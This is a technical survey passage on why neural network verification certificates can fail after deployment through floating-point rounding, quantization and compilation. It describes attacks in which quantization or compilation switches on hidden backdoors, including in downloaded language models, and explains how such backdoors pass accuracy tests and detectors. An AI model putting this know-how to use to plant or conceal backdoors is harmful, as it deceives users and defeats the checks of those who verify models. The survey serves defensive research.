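Activation functions can cause further differences. The machine computes a ReLU exactly, but Park and colleagues point out that implementations of functions such as tanh and GELU are often off by several units in the last place. The error can vary between libraries even if every sum is identical. Murray's theory excludes activation functions that round, although it could probably include them by adding an error term for each.

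### What different attackers can do

One objection to Szász and colleagues' attack is that it requires control of the weights and some knowledge of the deployed environment. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a neuron that adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³, so a company that verifies a network it trained itself has little reason to worry about these detectors.

Szász and colleagues reply that people also want to certify networks they do not trust. This is a good reply for anyone who downloads weights or buys a model. A certificate is most useful when the user has no other reason to trust the supplier, so it needs to be valid even if the supplier is dishonest. But the reply does not make the attack more relevant to networks from a trusted source.

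The objection that an attacker must know the environment is weaker, because the attacker needs to know only one feature that differs between verification and use. The number format is often easy to guess, and most users rely on a few common libraries and types of GPU. A wrong guess also does the attacker little harm, because the backdoor stays off, as Order3 did. The severity of the risk depends on what the attacker controls.

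An attacker who can choose only the inputs has to find one for which the certificate has almost no slack. Jia and Rinard did this against a complete verifier by darkening images until it could only just prove them robust. Murray attacked a Lipschitz certifier, and on naturally trained networks the counterexamples had radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in float16, but only between 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ in float64. Even the largest float16 radius is about one-sixteenth of the smallest standard radius for these models. An input attacker therefore gains little against an ordinary network, unless someone uses a complete verifier and lets the attacker choose the image to certify.

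**Weights.** An attacker who controls the weights can do much more. The attacker doesn't need a detector, because Murray's networks with very large biases have large rounding errors on any machine that uses float32. The biases increased the difference between real-arithmetic and floating-point outputs about a millionfold, but the accuracy of the MNIST network fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change, and a certifier that works in real arithmetic computes almost the same margins as before.

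Park and colleagues prove that, for many common activation functions, including ReLU, floating-point networks can exactly represent every function from a given set of floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs, whatever the summation order. Rounding therefore doesn't prevent an attacker from building a network with any desired behaviour. The theorem doesn't by itself provide an attack, because it doesn't show that the same weights would look harmless in real arithmetic.

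Inspecting the weights offers some protection, because a value such as 2⁵³ stands out in a network whose other weights are mostly below 1. However, an attacker can spread a large factor over several layers, so checking individual weights isn't enough. A rounding bound for the whole network is more reliable, because it grows with the intermediate values regardless of which weights produce them.

**Environment.** An attacker who can influence only the environment has little effect on an ordinary network. In the experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, changing the order of additions but not the inputs caused only two or three extra errors in 500 classifications. The effect could be much larger if the attacker also supplied the weights. The weights could, for example, contain a detector that responds to batch size and stays off during the buyer's tests. The attacker could then try to activate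 it by sending many requests at once, which needs no special access to the server. This seems feasible, since a change in batch size was enough to activate a backdoor on MNIST, although an attacker cannot fully control how a busy server groups its requests.

The operator can also activate a backdoor by accident. Updating a library, replacing a GPU or switching to a lower-precision number format changes the environment, and operators often make such changes after verification.

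## Quantization after verification

Quantization usually alters a network more than any other change an operator might make after verification. It replaces the weights, and often the activations (the values that neurons pass on), with values from a small set of numbers, such as 8-bit or 4-bit integers. The network then needs less memory and usually runs faster. According to *QEBVerif* (2022), a paper on the errors quantization causes, Tesla's self-driving chip stores all of a network's weights and data as 8-bit integers.

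### How quantization works

The usual formula turns a real number r into an integer q:

q = round(r/s + z).

The scale s is the distance between neighbouring grid values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. If q falls outside the available range, which is 0 to 255 for unsigned 8-bit integers, the program clips it to the nearest end. The program then computes s(q − z) to recover an approximation of r.

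*Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025) gives an example with scale s = 0.1 and zero point z = 10. The number 3.7 becomes 47, which converts back to exactly 3.7. But 3.75 becomes 48, which converts back to 3.8, and 30 is clipped to 255, which converts back to 24.5. Rounding causes an error of at most s/2, but the error from clipping has no upper limit. A smaller scale reduces the rounding error but clips more values.

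Weight-only quantization stores the weights as small integers and converts them back to floating point before multiplying. It is common for large language models, where memory is often the bottleneck. Integer-only inference also quantizes the activations and does all the multiplications and additions on integers. Some systems fall in between, such as the networks that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen study, which have quantized weights and activations but floating-point sums and biases.

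Developers can quantize a network after ordinary training, or they can simulate the rounding during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. The second method, called quantization-aware training, often preserves accuracy better, but it doesn't guarantee that the quantized network will agree with the original on any particular input.

### Larger errors, simpler arithmetic

Float32 rounding changes a number by at most 0.000006% of its value, but quantization is far coarser. If W is the largest absolute value of any weight in a layer and the grid is symmetric around zero, neighbouring 8-bit values are W/127 apart, so a weight can move by up to 0.4% of W. With 4 bits they are W/7 apart, and a weight can move by up to 7% of W. In both cases, any weight whose magnitude is less than half the spacing becomes zero.

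Yet the effect of quantization is easier to specify exactly. The weights change once, and anyone can read the new values from the file. Weight-only quantization produces another network with known weights, which an ordinary verifier can analyse after converting the integers back. But the deployed network still adds in floating point, so rounding and summation order remain problems.

Integer-only inference removes most of those problems too. Integer addition is exact and gives the same result in any order, as long as nothing overflows. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives 2k + log₂(n) + 1 as the number of bits needed to add n products of k-bit integers without overflow. For 1,000 products of 8-bit integers, this is 27 bits, which fits in the 32-bit registers these systems usually use.

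Rounding then happens only when the program scales a sum back to 8 bits, and the verifier's encoding has to match how the program does it. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, describe this step as rounding towards zero, but encode it as an arithmetic right shift, which rounds down. For −3 divided by 2, rounding towards zero gives −1 and the shift gives −2. If the neuron then adds a bias of 2, its output is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Their formula also adds the bias after rounding, while the one in Henzinger and colleagues' paper adds it before. Either convention is fine as long as the deployed network uses the same one.

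### A certificate that fails at its centre

A small example shows how a correct proof can stop applying once a network is quantized. Suppose a network computes the score 0.26·x₁ − 0.24·x₂ and chooses class A if the score is negative and class B if it is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.6), the score is 0.13 − 0.144 = −0.014. Changing each input by up to 0.02 can raise the score by at most 0.02 × (0.26 + 0.24) = 0.01. The score therefore stays at or below −0.004, and a verifier can certify class A for the whole region.

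If the operator rounds the weights to steps of 0.1, they become 0.3 and −0.2. The score at (0.5, 0.6) is then 0.15 − 0.12 = +0.03, and over the certified region it ranges from 0.02 to 0.04. The quantized network therefore chooses class B for every input in the region certified as class A, including the unperturbed one.

An ordinary test would catch this failure, but a finer grid can cause a less obvious one. A symmetric 4-bit grid leaves the weight 0.26 unchanged and rounds 0.24 to about 0.223. The score at the centre is then −0.004, which still gives class A, so a test on the original input would pass. But the certificate is false, because the score at (0.52, 0.58) is +0.006, which no longer gives class A.

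Quantizing to 8 bits changes each weight by at most about 0.001, which changes the score by less than 0.0012 anywhere in the region. The proof has 0.004 of slack, so the certificate still holds for the quantized network.

### More bits do not always mean more robustness

Giacobbe and colleagues show that a network can become less robust as its precision increases, so an operator can't verify a coarse version and assume that any finer one is safe to deploy. Their example is a tiny network that truncates each result to a fixed number of binary digits after the point.

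For an input of 1.5, one part of the network halves the number, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5. The exact answer is 0.375, and three binary digits after the point are enough to represent every step. With one digit, halving gives 0.5 instead of 0.75, and the answer is 0.5. With two digits, the final 0.375 becomes 0.25. If the decision boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.375, the two-digit version assigns a different class from the one-digit and three-digit versions.

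They then tested an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. They quantized it to between 6 and 10 bits and checked whether changing each pixel by one or two grey levels could alter the class. For comparison, they verified the original classifier with Reluplex, a complete verifier for real arithmetic. The table covers the 244 images for which every check finished in time.

| Bits | Accuracy | Robust after quantization | Robust only in real arithmetic | Robust only after quantization |
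|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 69.7% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 86.5% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 88.9% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Original | 94.7% | 91.4% | – | – |

The fourth column counts the false certificates an operator would get by verifying the original network and deploying the quantized one. At 6 bits, this is 61 of the 244 images. Most of these failures probably occur without an attack, because the 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6% of the images unmodified, and small pixel changes add only another 3.7%. The 0.4% at 9 and 10 bits is a single image.

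In this experiment, overall robustness never falls as the number of bits rises, but the robustness of individual images can. Giacobbe and colleagues found images that were robust at 7 bits but open to attack at 9 and 10. A proof of robustness at one precision therefore does not guarantee that the same image is robust at another.

Attacks don't reliably transfer to quantized networks either. Of the attacks that Reluplex found on the original network, 6% failed on the 7-bit version and 20% on the 10-bit version, although each figure is based on about 20 images or fewer. A standard attack method adapted to quantized networks missed about one in ten of the vulnerable images at 7 bits, so testing the quantized network with attacks alone would also have overstated its robustness.

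In the same study, Giacobbe and colleagues also examined gender bias in a network trained to predict students' mathematics scores. They computed the largest possible difference between the predictions for two students who differ only in gender, which was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits. The average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points throughout, so measuring it would not have revealed the increase in bias.

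### What PSPACE-hardness means here

The median time to check these networks was 18 minutes per image at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits. Henzinger and colleagues asked whether verifying quantized networks is inherently harder than verifying networks in real arithmetic, or whether the tools were just less mature.

For ReLU networks in real arithmetic, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the permitted inputs and outputs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the required property can use bit-vector logic, which applies operations such as AND and NOT to all the bits of a number at once. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size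 of the input, however long it takes, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger, though nobody has proved this.

The proof starts from a known PSPACE-complete problem, that of deciding whether a logical formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true. An example of such a formula is "for every x there is a y that differs from x". If the formula has k "for all" variables, there are 2ᵏ combinations of their values, and each "there exists" variable may need a different value for each combination. The proof packs these 2ᵏ choices into the bits of a single input to the network. A bitwise formula on the outputs then checks all the combinations at once.

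This relies on numbers that are 2ᵏ bits long. The problem description stays short only because it gives each number's length in binary. For k = 20, a number has about a million bits, but its length takes only 21 bits to write.

No deployed network uses numbers like that. With a fixed width such as 8 bits, a counterexample is a short list of small integers. A computer can quickly run the network on it and check the output, so the search for a counterexample is in NP, as it is for real arithmetic. The theorem therefore doesn't show that verifying an 8-bit network is in a harder class than verifying the original. Henzinger and colleagues point out that their logic is more expressive than the linear inequalities people usually verify. They know only that the general problem lies between PSPACE and the much larger class NEXP.

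They suggest that the theorem helps explain why tools for quantized networks handle smaller networks. A more direct explanation is that rounding makes the functions more complicated. An ordinary ReLU consists of two straight pieces, while an 8-bit ReLU is a staircase with up to 256 levels. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that a mixed-integer program needs one yes-or-no variable per neuron to describe an ordinary ReLU exactly, but ten for an 8-bit ReLU.

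### Verifying the quantized network directly

The simplest remedy is to quantize first and then verify the quantized network. Giacobbe and colleagues do this with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. They describe every integer operation in the network bit by bit and use the solver to search for an input that changes the predicted class.

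The order of addition greatly affected the speed of the solver, Boolector. It timed out on all networks above 6 bits when the formula added terms one at a time, as the hardware does, but managed 10 bits when the formula repeatedly split each sum into halves. Regrouping sums this way could make a floating-point proof unsound, but it is harmless with integers. On a convolutional network of 2,238 neurons, the method proved 99% of the tested images robust at 6 bits but timed out on every image at 7 bits or more.

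Henzinger and colleagues made the same approach much faster by first computing an interval for each neuron. Interval analysis suits integer networks well because the sums are exact and neither rounding nor clipping reverses the order of two numbers. If the interval shows that a neuron's sum can never be negative or too large, the solver can skip clipping for that neuron.

On a 6-bit MNIST network, the new method solved 318 of 391 cases, compared with 63 for the original. The median time for solved cases fell from 8,803 seconds to 5 seconds. Part of the gain came from a newer solver component. With that change alone, the original method solved 115 cases, with a median time of 2,798 seconds. Simplifying the clipping mattered most. Without that step, the new method solved only 88 cases. The full method solved every case when pixels could change by one grey level, but only 56% when they could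 change by four.

*QVIP* (2022) instead uses integer linear programming, which can encode rounding exactly, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. For example, q is v divided by 16 and rounded down if q is an integer and 16q ≤ v ≤ 16q + 15.

Binarized networks are the extreme case of quantization, with only two possible values for each weight and activation. A neuron counts how many of its inputs match its weights and switches on if the count is high enough. This condition can be expressed entirely in true-or-false variables, so a SAT solver can check the whole network. Henzinger and colleagues report that this works for networks of reasonable size, but that few people use binarized networks in practice.

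Each of these methods proves something about a single quantized version of the network. If users choose their own format after downloading a model, each format needs a separate proof.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

A second approach keeps the original certificate and bounds how much quantization can change the scores. As with the rounding bound, the certificate still holds if the verified margin exceeds the largest possible change. In the two-weight example, the slack of 0.004 covers the 8-bit error but not the 4-bit error, which can reach about 0.011.

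*QEBVerif* aims to verify such bounds for whole networks. It argues that existing quantization methods are designed to preserve accuracy but can't guarantee robustness, partly because quantization can amplify small changes to the input.

Analysing the two networks separately gives loose bounds on how much their outputs differ. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0 and 10 in the original network and between 0 and 10.1 in the quantized one. From these intervals alone, the outputs could differ by up to 10.1, even if they never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input. Tracking the difference between each pair of matching neurons through the layers gives much tighter bounds. When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen added this to their analysis of a 16-bit credit-default network, the bound fell from 5.54 to 0.23 under the same time limit.

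*Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case where the final format is unknown. It bounds the largest discrepancy between a network and any quantized version whose rounding stays within a given limit. A fast interval-based variant can run during training to produce networks that tolerate any such quantization. However, the bound covers only the inputs in a finite dataset.

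Bounds on the scores can be stricter than necessary, since a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) therefore looks for the lowest precision at which the same class still scores highest, even if the scores change.

### Guaranteeing that the classes match

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen build a system that always returns the same class as the original network but uses the quantized network when it can. For each class, their program CoMPAQt computes the highest margin with which the quantized network can choose that class on any input that the original network classifies differently. If the quantized network's margin is above this threshold, its answer must match the original's.

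They illustrate such a disagreement with a small 4-bit network. For the input (0.7, 0), the original network computes scores of 0 and 0.01 and chooses the second class. The quantized network stores 0.7 as 11/15, or about 0.73, and a weight of 0.9 as 14/15. Its first score rises to about 0.07, so it chooses the first class. The system would not accept this answer, because its margin is only about 0.06 and a correct threshold for the first class would be at least that high.

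When the margin is too small, the system reruns the input at a higher precision. It can go from 8 to 12 to 16 bits, and finally to the original network if the margin is still too small. The table shows the results for a convolutional MNIST network on the test set. The computation figures include the reruns and assume that the computation per multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits.

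| Starting precision | Answers that match the original | Answers guaranteed to match without a retry | Cost of the full system relative to float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 99.03% | 15.0% | 34% |
| 12 bits | 99.92% | 94.9% | 27% |
| 16 bits | 99.99% | 99.6% | 45% |

At 8 bits, the quantized network is nearly always right, but the threshold can confirm only 15% of its answers, so starting at 12 bits takes less computation. On two smaller datasets about income and credit, 8 bits was usually the best starting point. Across all the networks tested with quantization after training, the system cut the estimated computation for multiplications to between a quarter and a half of that for float32, depending on the starting precision. These are estimates, not measured running times, and the device has to store every version of the network.

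Small disagreements can add up when a network makes many decisions in a row. In 10,000 simulated flights with a collision-avoidance system, the aircraft's paths under 8-bit networks differed from those under the original by an average of 72,104 feet, or more than 13 miles. Even at 16 bits, the average difference was 4,669 feet. The corrected system followed the original path every time, with about a sixth of the computation for multiplication.

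A certificate for the original network also applies to the corrected system, because both always choose the same class. But CoMPAQt extends MIPVerify and shares its weaknesses, since it models the original network without rounding and relies on Gurobi. The networks were also small, with at most 100 hidden neurons in the fully connected ones, and the computation for each class often reached its 90-minute limit. When that happens, the threshold is still valid but higher than necessary.

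Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a second system for devices that can't store high-precision versions. It trains several networks for the same task and uses the first whose quantized version passes its threshold. This is less useful for preserving a certificate, because the answer may match a network other than the verified one.

### Backdoors that quantization switches on

Quantization errors are ordinarily accidental, but an attacker can also plan them. Such an attack resembles the backdoors that respond to precision or summation order, except that the user activates it by quantizing the model.

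Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021). They adapted quantization-aware training to produce a network that behaves normally at full precision but fails when quantized. The table compares accuracy before and after 8-bit quantization on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset.

| Network and dataset | Clean, 32 bits | Clean, 8 bits | Attacked, 32 bits | Attacked, 8 bits |
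|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 84.7% | 82.5% | 19.4% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.8% | 8.9% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 42.4% | 41.7% | 42.6% | 2.8% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so 10% is no better than guessing. The damage depends on choosing the weights carefully. When Hong and colleagues perturbed 40 clean networks with random noise of similar size, quantization lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 13 percentage points.

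A user who tested the 8-bit model would notice such a collapse, but the attack can be more selective. In one version, an 8-bit MobileNetV2 misclassified every image of one class but classified 91.1% of the others correctly. In another, quantization activated a backdoor that responded only to images with a particular pattern. Accuracy on normal test images stayed high before and after quantization, so an ordinary accuracy test of the deployed model would miss the backdoor.

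Changing the quantization method doesn't reliably prevent these attacks. They also worked with methods that remove extreme weights or activations, although a method that accounts for how sensitive the loss is to each change offered some protection. Of the defences Hong and colleagues examined, only retraining was consistently effective, but retraining just the final layer for a new task left the attack in place.

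*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) extended the idea to language models. Many users download a full-precision model from a public site such as Hugging Face and quantize it on their own computers. The attack makes the downloaded model look harmless and score well on benchmarks, but after quantization it may write insecure code, refuse reasonable requests or insert content the attacker chose.

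This is possible because many full-precision networks become the same network after rounding. With steps of 0.1, the weight pairs (0.26, −0.24) and (0.34, −0.16) both round to (0.3, −0.2). At the input (0.5, 0.6), the first pair gives a score of −0.014 and the second gives +0.074. Someone who wants a particular quantized network can therefore choose among many full-precision versions, including ones that behave quite differently. Coarser grids allow a wider choice. For the same largest weight, the steps of a symmetric 4-bit grid are about 18 times as wide as those of an 8-bit grid.

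In 2025 they followed this with an attack on GGUF, a file format that many people use to run language models on their own computers. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who loses control of the model after uploading it, and users who may choose 8-bit integers or one of two 4-bit formats. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) builds on Egashira and colleagues' design and examines whether a backdoor made for one quantization method also works with others. It notes that coarser quantization can make an attack easier, but success also depends on the method and the model.

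The language models in these attacks had passed tests but had not been formally verified, so the attacks didn't break any certificates. The weakness is the same, though, because users ran a different network from the one tested. Egashira and colleagues call for stricter security checks as part of quantization. At a minimum, this means repeating the safety tests on the quantized model in every format people are likely to use. Such tests can still miss behaviour that appears only with a rare input.

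A proof about the quantized network would cover those inputs too, if they lie in the verified region. A correct bound on the difference between the two networks would also help, because it must be at least as large as the change the backdoor causes. But the largest network mentioned here that anyone verified bit by bit had 2,238 neurons, far smaller than a modern language model.

### When unlearned knowledge comes back

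Quantization can also restore knowledge that a developer has removed from a language model, even without an attacker. Developers use a process called unlearning to remove things such as private data or copyrighted text. They usually adjust the existing weights, because training a new model without that data would cost far more. They try to keep the adjustments small so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities.

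Rounding can cancel small adjustments. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.28 to 0.26 and the grid has steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.3. When this happens to most of the weights, the quantized model is almost identical to a quantized version of the original, and it may still reproduce the material that unlearning was meant to remove. The risk is greater with 4 bits than with 8 because more adjustments are too small to change the rounded value.

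Larger changes to the weights are more likely to survive rounding, but they may also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. The developer can test for the unwanted knowledge both before and after quantization. But if users quantize the model themselves, a successful test of the full-precision version doesn't show that the knowledge is gone from the versions they run.

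## Compilation and format conversion after verification

An operator who keeps the original number format still has to turn the verified file into a running program. The converters and compilers that do this also rewrite the network, mostly to make it faster. Most of these rewrites change only the rounding, but some change the function the network computes in real arithmetic, and either kind can make a certificate false.

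### From the verified file to the running program

Developers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that describes the network as a graph of operations. Most verifiers read this file. For deployment, a deep-learning compiler turns the network into code for a particular processor. The compiler's front end simplifies the graph, for example by merging neighbouring operations, and its back end generates code for each remaining operation and arranges it to suit the hardware (Chen, Peng et al., 2025, *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*). When the program runs, a library may still choose between several kernels, as an earlier section explained.

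The verified file and the deployed program may therefore be produced from the same trained network in different ways, and nothing guarantees that they produce the same outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that conversion to ONNX is still largely manual and unverified. Most verification papers nevertheless assume that a guarantee for the ONNX file also holds for the original network.

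ONNX has no formal semantics and doesn't fix the order of operations. The documentation for its convolution operator describes the calculation in one sentence, without a formula. These details matter in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If a score is 100, its exponential is too large for float32, and a direct implementation divides infinity by infinity. Many implementations avoid this by first subtracting the same number from every score, which doesn't change the result in real arithmetic. Users have to read the library's source code to find out which version it uses.

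The table lists common changes between the file and the program. "Same" assumes that the converter or compiler has no bugs.

| Step | What changes | Real-arithmetic function |
|---|---|---|
| Export to ONNX | File format, sometimes the operations used | Same |
| Folding a normalisation layer | Its constants become part of the weights | Same, until the new weights are rounded |
| Operator fusion | One kernel does the work of several | Same |
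| Fused multiply-add | One rounding instead of two | Same |
| Reassociation | Grouping of additions | Same |
| Winograd convolution | Different products and sums | Same |
| Flushing to zero | Tiny results become zero | Same |
| Lower precision for intermediate results | Coarser rounding | Same |
| Lower precision for weights | The weights themselves | Different |
| Approximate operations | For example, a faster but inexact search for the largest scores | Different |

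Automatic lower precision appears twice because it can round the weights, which has the same effect as quantization, or only the intermediate results, which leaves the verified weights unchanged.

### Folding a normalisation layer

Batch normalisation rescales a neuron's sum v, using a mean μ and a variance σ² measured during training:

y = γ(v − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β.

Here γ and β are learned constants, and c is a small number that prevents division by zero. All of these are fixed after training. Since v = wx + b, a compiler can remove the layer by replacing w with sw and b with s(b − μ) + β, where s = γ/√(σ² + c).

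Chen and colleagues give an example in which the original network computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1 and the compiled one computes 0.1x + 0.2. In real arithmetic the two are equal for every x. The next table shows both calculations in float32 for x = 2, assuming that the compiler calculates the new bias from the stored values of 0.3 and 0.1, which are rounded because binary floating point cannot represent either number exactly.

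| Step | Original | Folded |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply 2 by the weight | 0.2000000030 | 0.2000000030 |
| Bias | 0.3000000119 | 0.2000000179 |
| Add the bias | 0.5000000000 | 0.4000000358 |
| Subtract the mean, 0.1000000015 | 0.4000000060 | – |

The results differ by 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is one unit in the last place. Normalisation can magnify such differences. If a neuron's sum hardly varied during training, σ² is close to zero, and with PyTorch's default c of 10⁻⁵ the layer multiplies any earlier error by about 300 before scaling it by γ.

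The compiler also had to round the new bias to store it, so even with exact arithmetic from then on, the folded network's output would be about 7 × 10⁻⁹ higher than the original's. A verifier therefore analyses a slightly different real-arithmetic model depending on whether it reads the file before or after folding.

### Which rewrites the rounding bound covers

A fused multiply-add computes ab + c in one instruction and rounds only the final result. Suppose a and b are both 1 + 2⁻¹² and c is −(1 + 2⁻¹¹). The exact answer is 2⁻²⁴. With separate float32 instructions, the product rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹ and the answer is 0, while the fused instruction gives 2⁻²⁴. A ReLU that follows would be active only in the fused version. The fused result is more accurate, but a verifier that modelled the two separate roundings exactly would have analysed the wrong program. The earlier order-independent bound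 covers both versions, because fusing only removes a rounding, and it also covers reassociation.

Operator fusion can also remove roundings. Separate kernels may write an intermediate result to memory in bfloat16, while a fused kernel can keep it in float32 until the end. If the verifier's bound allows for the extra rounding, the bound covers both cases.

Winograd convolution needs a different analysis. To apply a filter (g₀, g₁, g₂) at two neighbouring positions of the inputs d₀ to d₃, the direct method needs six multiplications. Winograd's method needs four, and computes the first output as the sum of these three products:

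- (d₀ − d₂)g₀
- (d₁ + d₂)(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
- (d₂ − d₁)(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

In real arithmetic, Winograd's three products sum to the correct answer, d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂. But the method subtracts an extra term, d₂g₀, in the first product and adds it back through the other two. With inputs (1, 0, 2²⁵, 0) and filter (1, 0, 0), the direct method gives 1. In float32, Winograd's first product rounds from 1 − 2²⁵ to −2²⁵, the other two are 2²⁴ each, and the result is 0. The ordinary error bound is less than a millionth here, because it depends only on the products in the direct formula. These inputs are extreme, but the example shows why Winograd had the largest errors of the five implementations that Jia and Rinard attacked.

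### The older problem in ordinary programs

People who verify aircraft and car software faced these problems well before neural network verifiers existed. Monniaux (2008), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, describes a C program that squares 10³⁰⁸ and divides the result by 10³⁰⁸. The square is too large for float64, so the answer should be infinity. But older Intel processors calculated in 80-bit registers, which can hold much larger numbers. With compiler optimisation, the square stayed in a register and the answer was 10³⁰⁸. Without optimisation, the program stored the square in memory as a float64 and printed infinity.

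Adding a line that printed the square also changed the optimised program's answer to infinity, because the compiler then had to store the square in memory. In another program, a variable passed a nonzero test but was zero when the program checked it again, although no statement had changed it.

Newer Intel-compatible processors have a floating-point unit that avoids the 80-bit problem, and most compilers for 64-bit PCs use it by default. But Monniaux describes other ways compilers can still alter a computation. The C standard lets them combine a multiplication and an addition into a fused instruction. It also defines a directive for turning this off, but the GCC version he tested ignored it and printed a warning. By default, Intel's compiler went beyond what the standard allows, splitting a sum into separate totals for odd and even positions so that the compiled code could add two numbers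 at once. GCC did this only if the user asked for relaxed arithmetic.

Relaxed settings may also let a compiler assume that "not a number" values never occur. The compiler can then swap one ReLU rule for another that agrees with it on every real number but handles "not a number" differently. The rule "x if x > 0, otherwise 0" turns "not a number" into 0, while "0 if x < 0, otherwise x" passes it on. Flushing tiny results to zero can make the difference between two different numbers exactly zero, so testing whether x − y = 0 no longer shows whether x = y.

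Monniaux warns that an analysis of the source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler makes unsafe changes. He also argues that floating-point programs can be verified, citing ASTRÉE, an analyser that accounts for rounding and has succeeded on flight-control software. A neural network stored as an ONNX file poses a further problem because, unlike C code, it doesn't specify an order of operations that a strict compiler can follow.

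### A production fault at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how precision settings and a compiler bug affected a large commercial service, the company's Claude language models, which sometimes gave worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025. The case involved no formal certificate, but Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases missed the problem.

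Two of the three faults were a routing error and a server misconfiguration, not compiler bugs. The routing error sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. The misconfiguration, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer.

The third fault began with a precision mismatch. The models computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the TPU's vector processor works in float32. XLA, the TPU compiler, can run some operations in float32 to save time, and the setting `xla_allow_excess_precision` permits this by default. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed, which could remove that token from consideration. For instance, if one operation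 computes the highest probability as 0.5003 and another rounds it to 0.5, a rule that keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.5003 discards the most probable token.

Anthropic first noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug. This bug was in approximate top-k, an operation the system used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Its approximations should affect only improbable tokens, but on TPUs it sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. The errors appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after approximate top-k and whether debugging tools were on, much like the effect of the print statement in Monniaux's program.

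Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to two other models. It switched to an exact search, ran more operations in float32 and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

The mismatch and the top-k bug call for different remedies. The extra precision was expected under the default setting, but it caused harm because it applied to only some of the operations. It changed only the rounding, so a verifier could allow for it with a rounding bound. No rounding bound would have covered the top-k bug, because it changed the function being computed.

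### Backdoors that compilation switches on

Chen and colleagues show that an attacker can exploit compilation even if the compiler is genuine and works as designed. They first tested three ordinary image classifiers with the compilers `torch.compile` (from PyTorch), Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime. On 100 test images per model, compilation always changed the scores slightly but never changed the predicted class. They report maximum differences between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². The low end is surprising, since neighbouring float32 numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart.

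Testing lets a developer confirm little more than that the original and compiled networks assign the same classes to a sample of inputs. The attack produces networks that pass this test. A trigger pattern in the corner of an image has no noticeable effect before compilation, but it makes the compiled network choose the attacker's class. The table covers six networks, each tested with the three compilers on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU.

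| Dataset (two networks each) | Random guessing | Trigger success before compilation | Trigger success after compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.7–10.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0–1.5% | 99.9–100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 96.6–100% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 100%, but the rate was exactly 100% for 20 of the 36 combinations. On images without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled networks' predictions matched at least 99.91% of the time. Accuracy was up to three percentage points lower than for clean networks, but a buyer with no clean version for comparison would probably not notice. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled networks.

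The attack can also target a single environment. A network aimed at `torch.compile` on a GPU responded to the trigger 99.79% of the time there, and no more often than chance with the other five combinations of compiler and processor. In smaller tests, the attack worked with two more compilers (TensorRT and one based on MLIR) and with language models that classify text.

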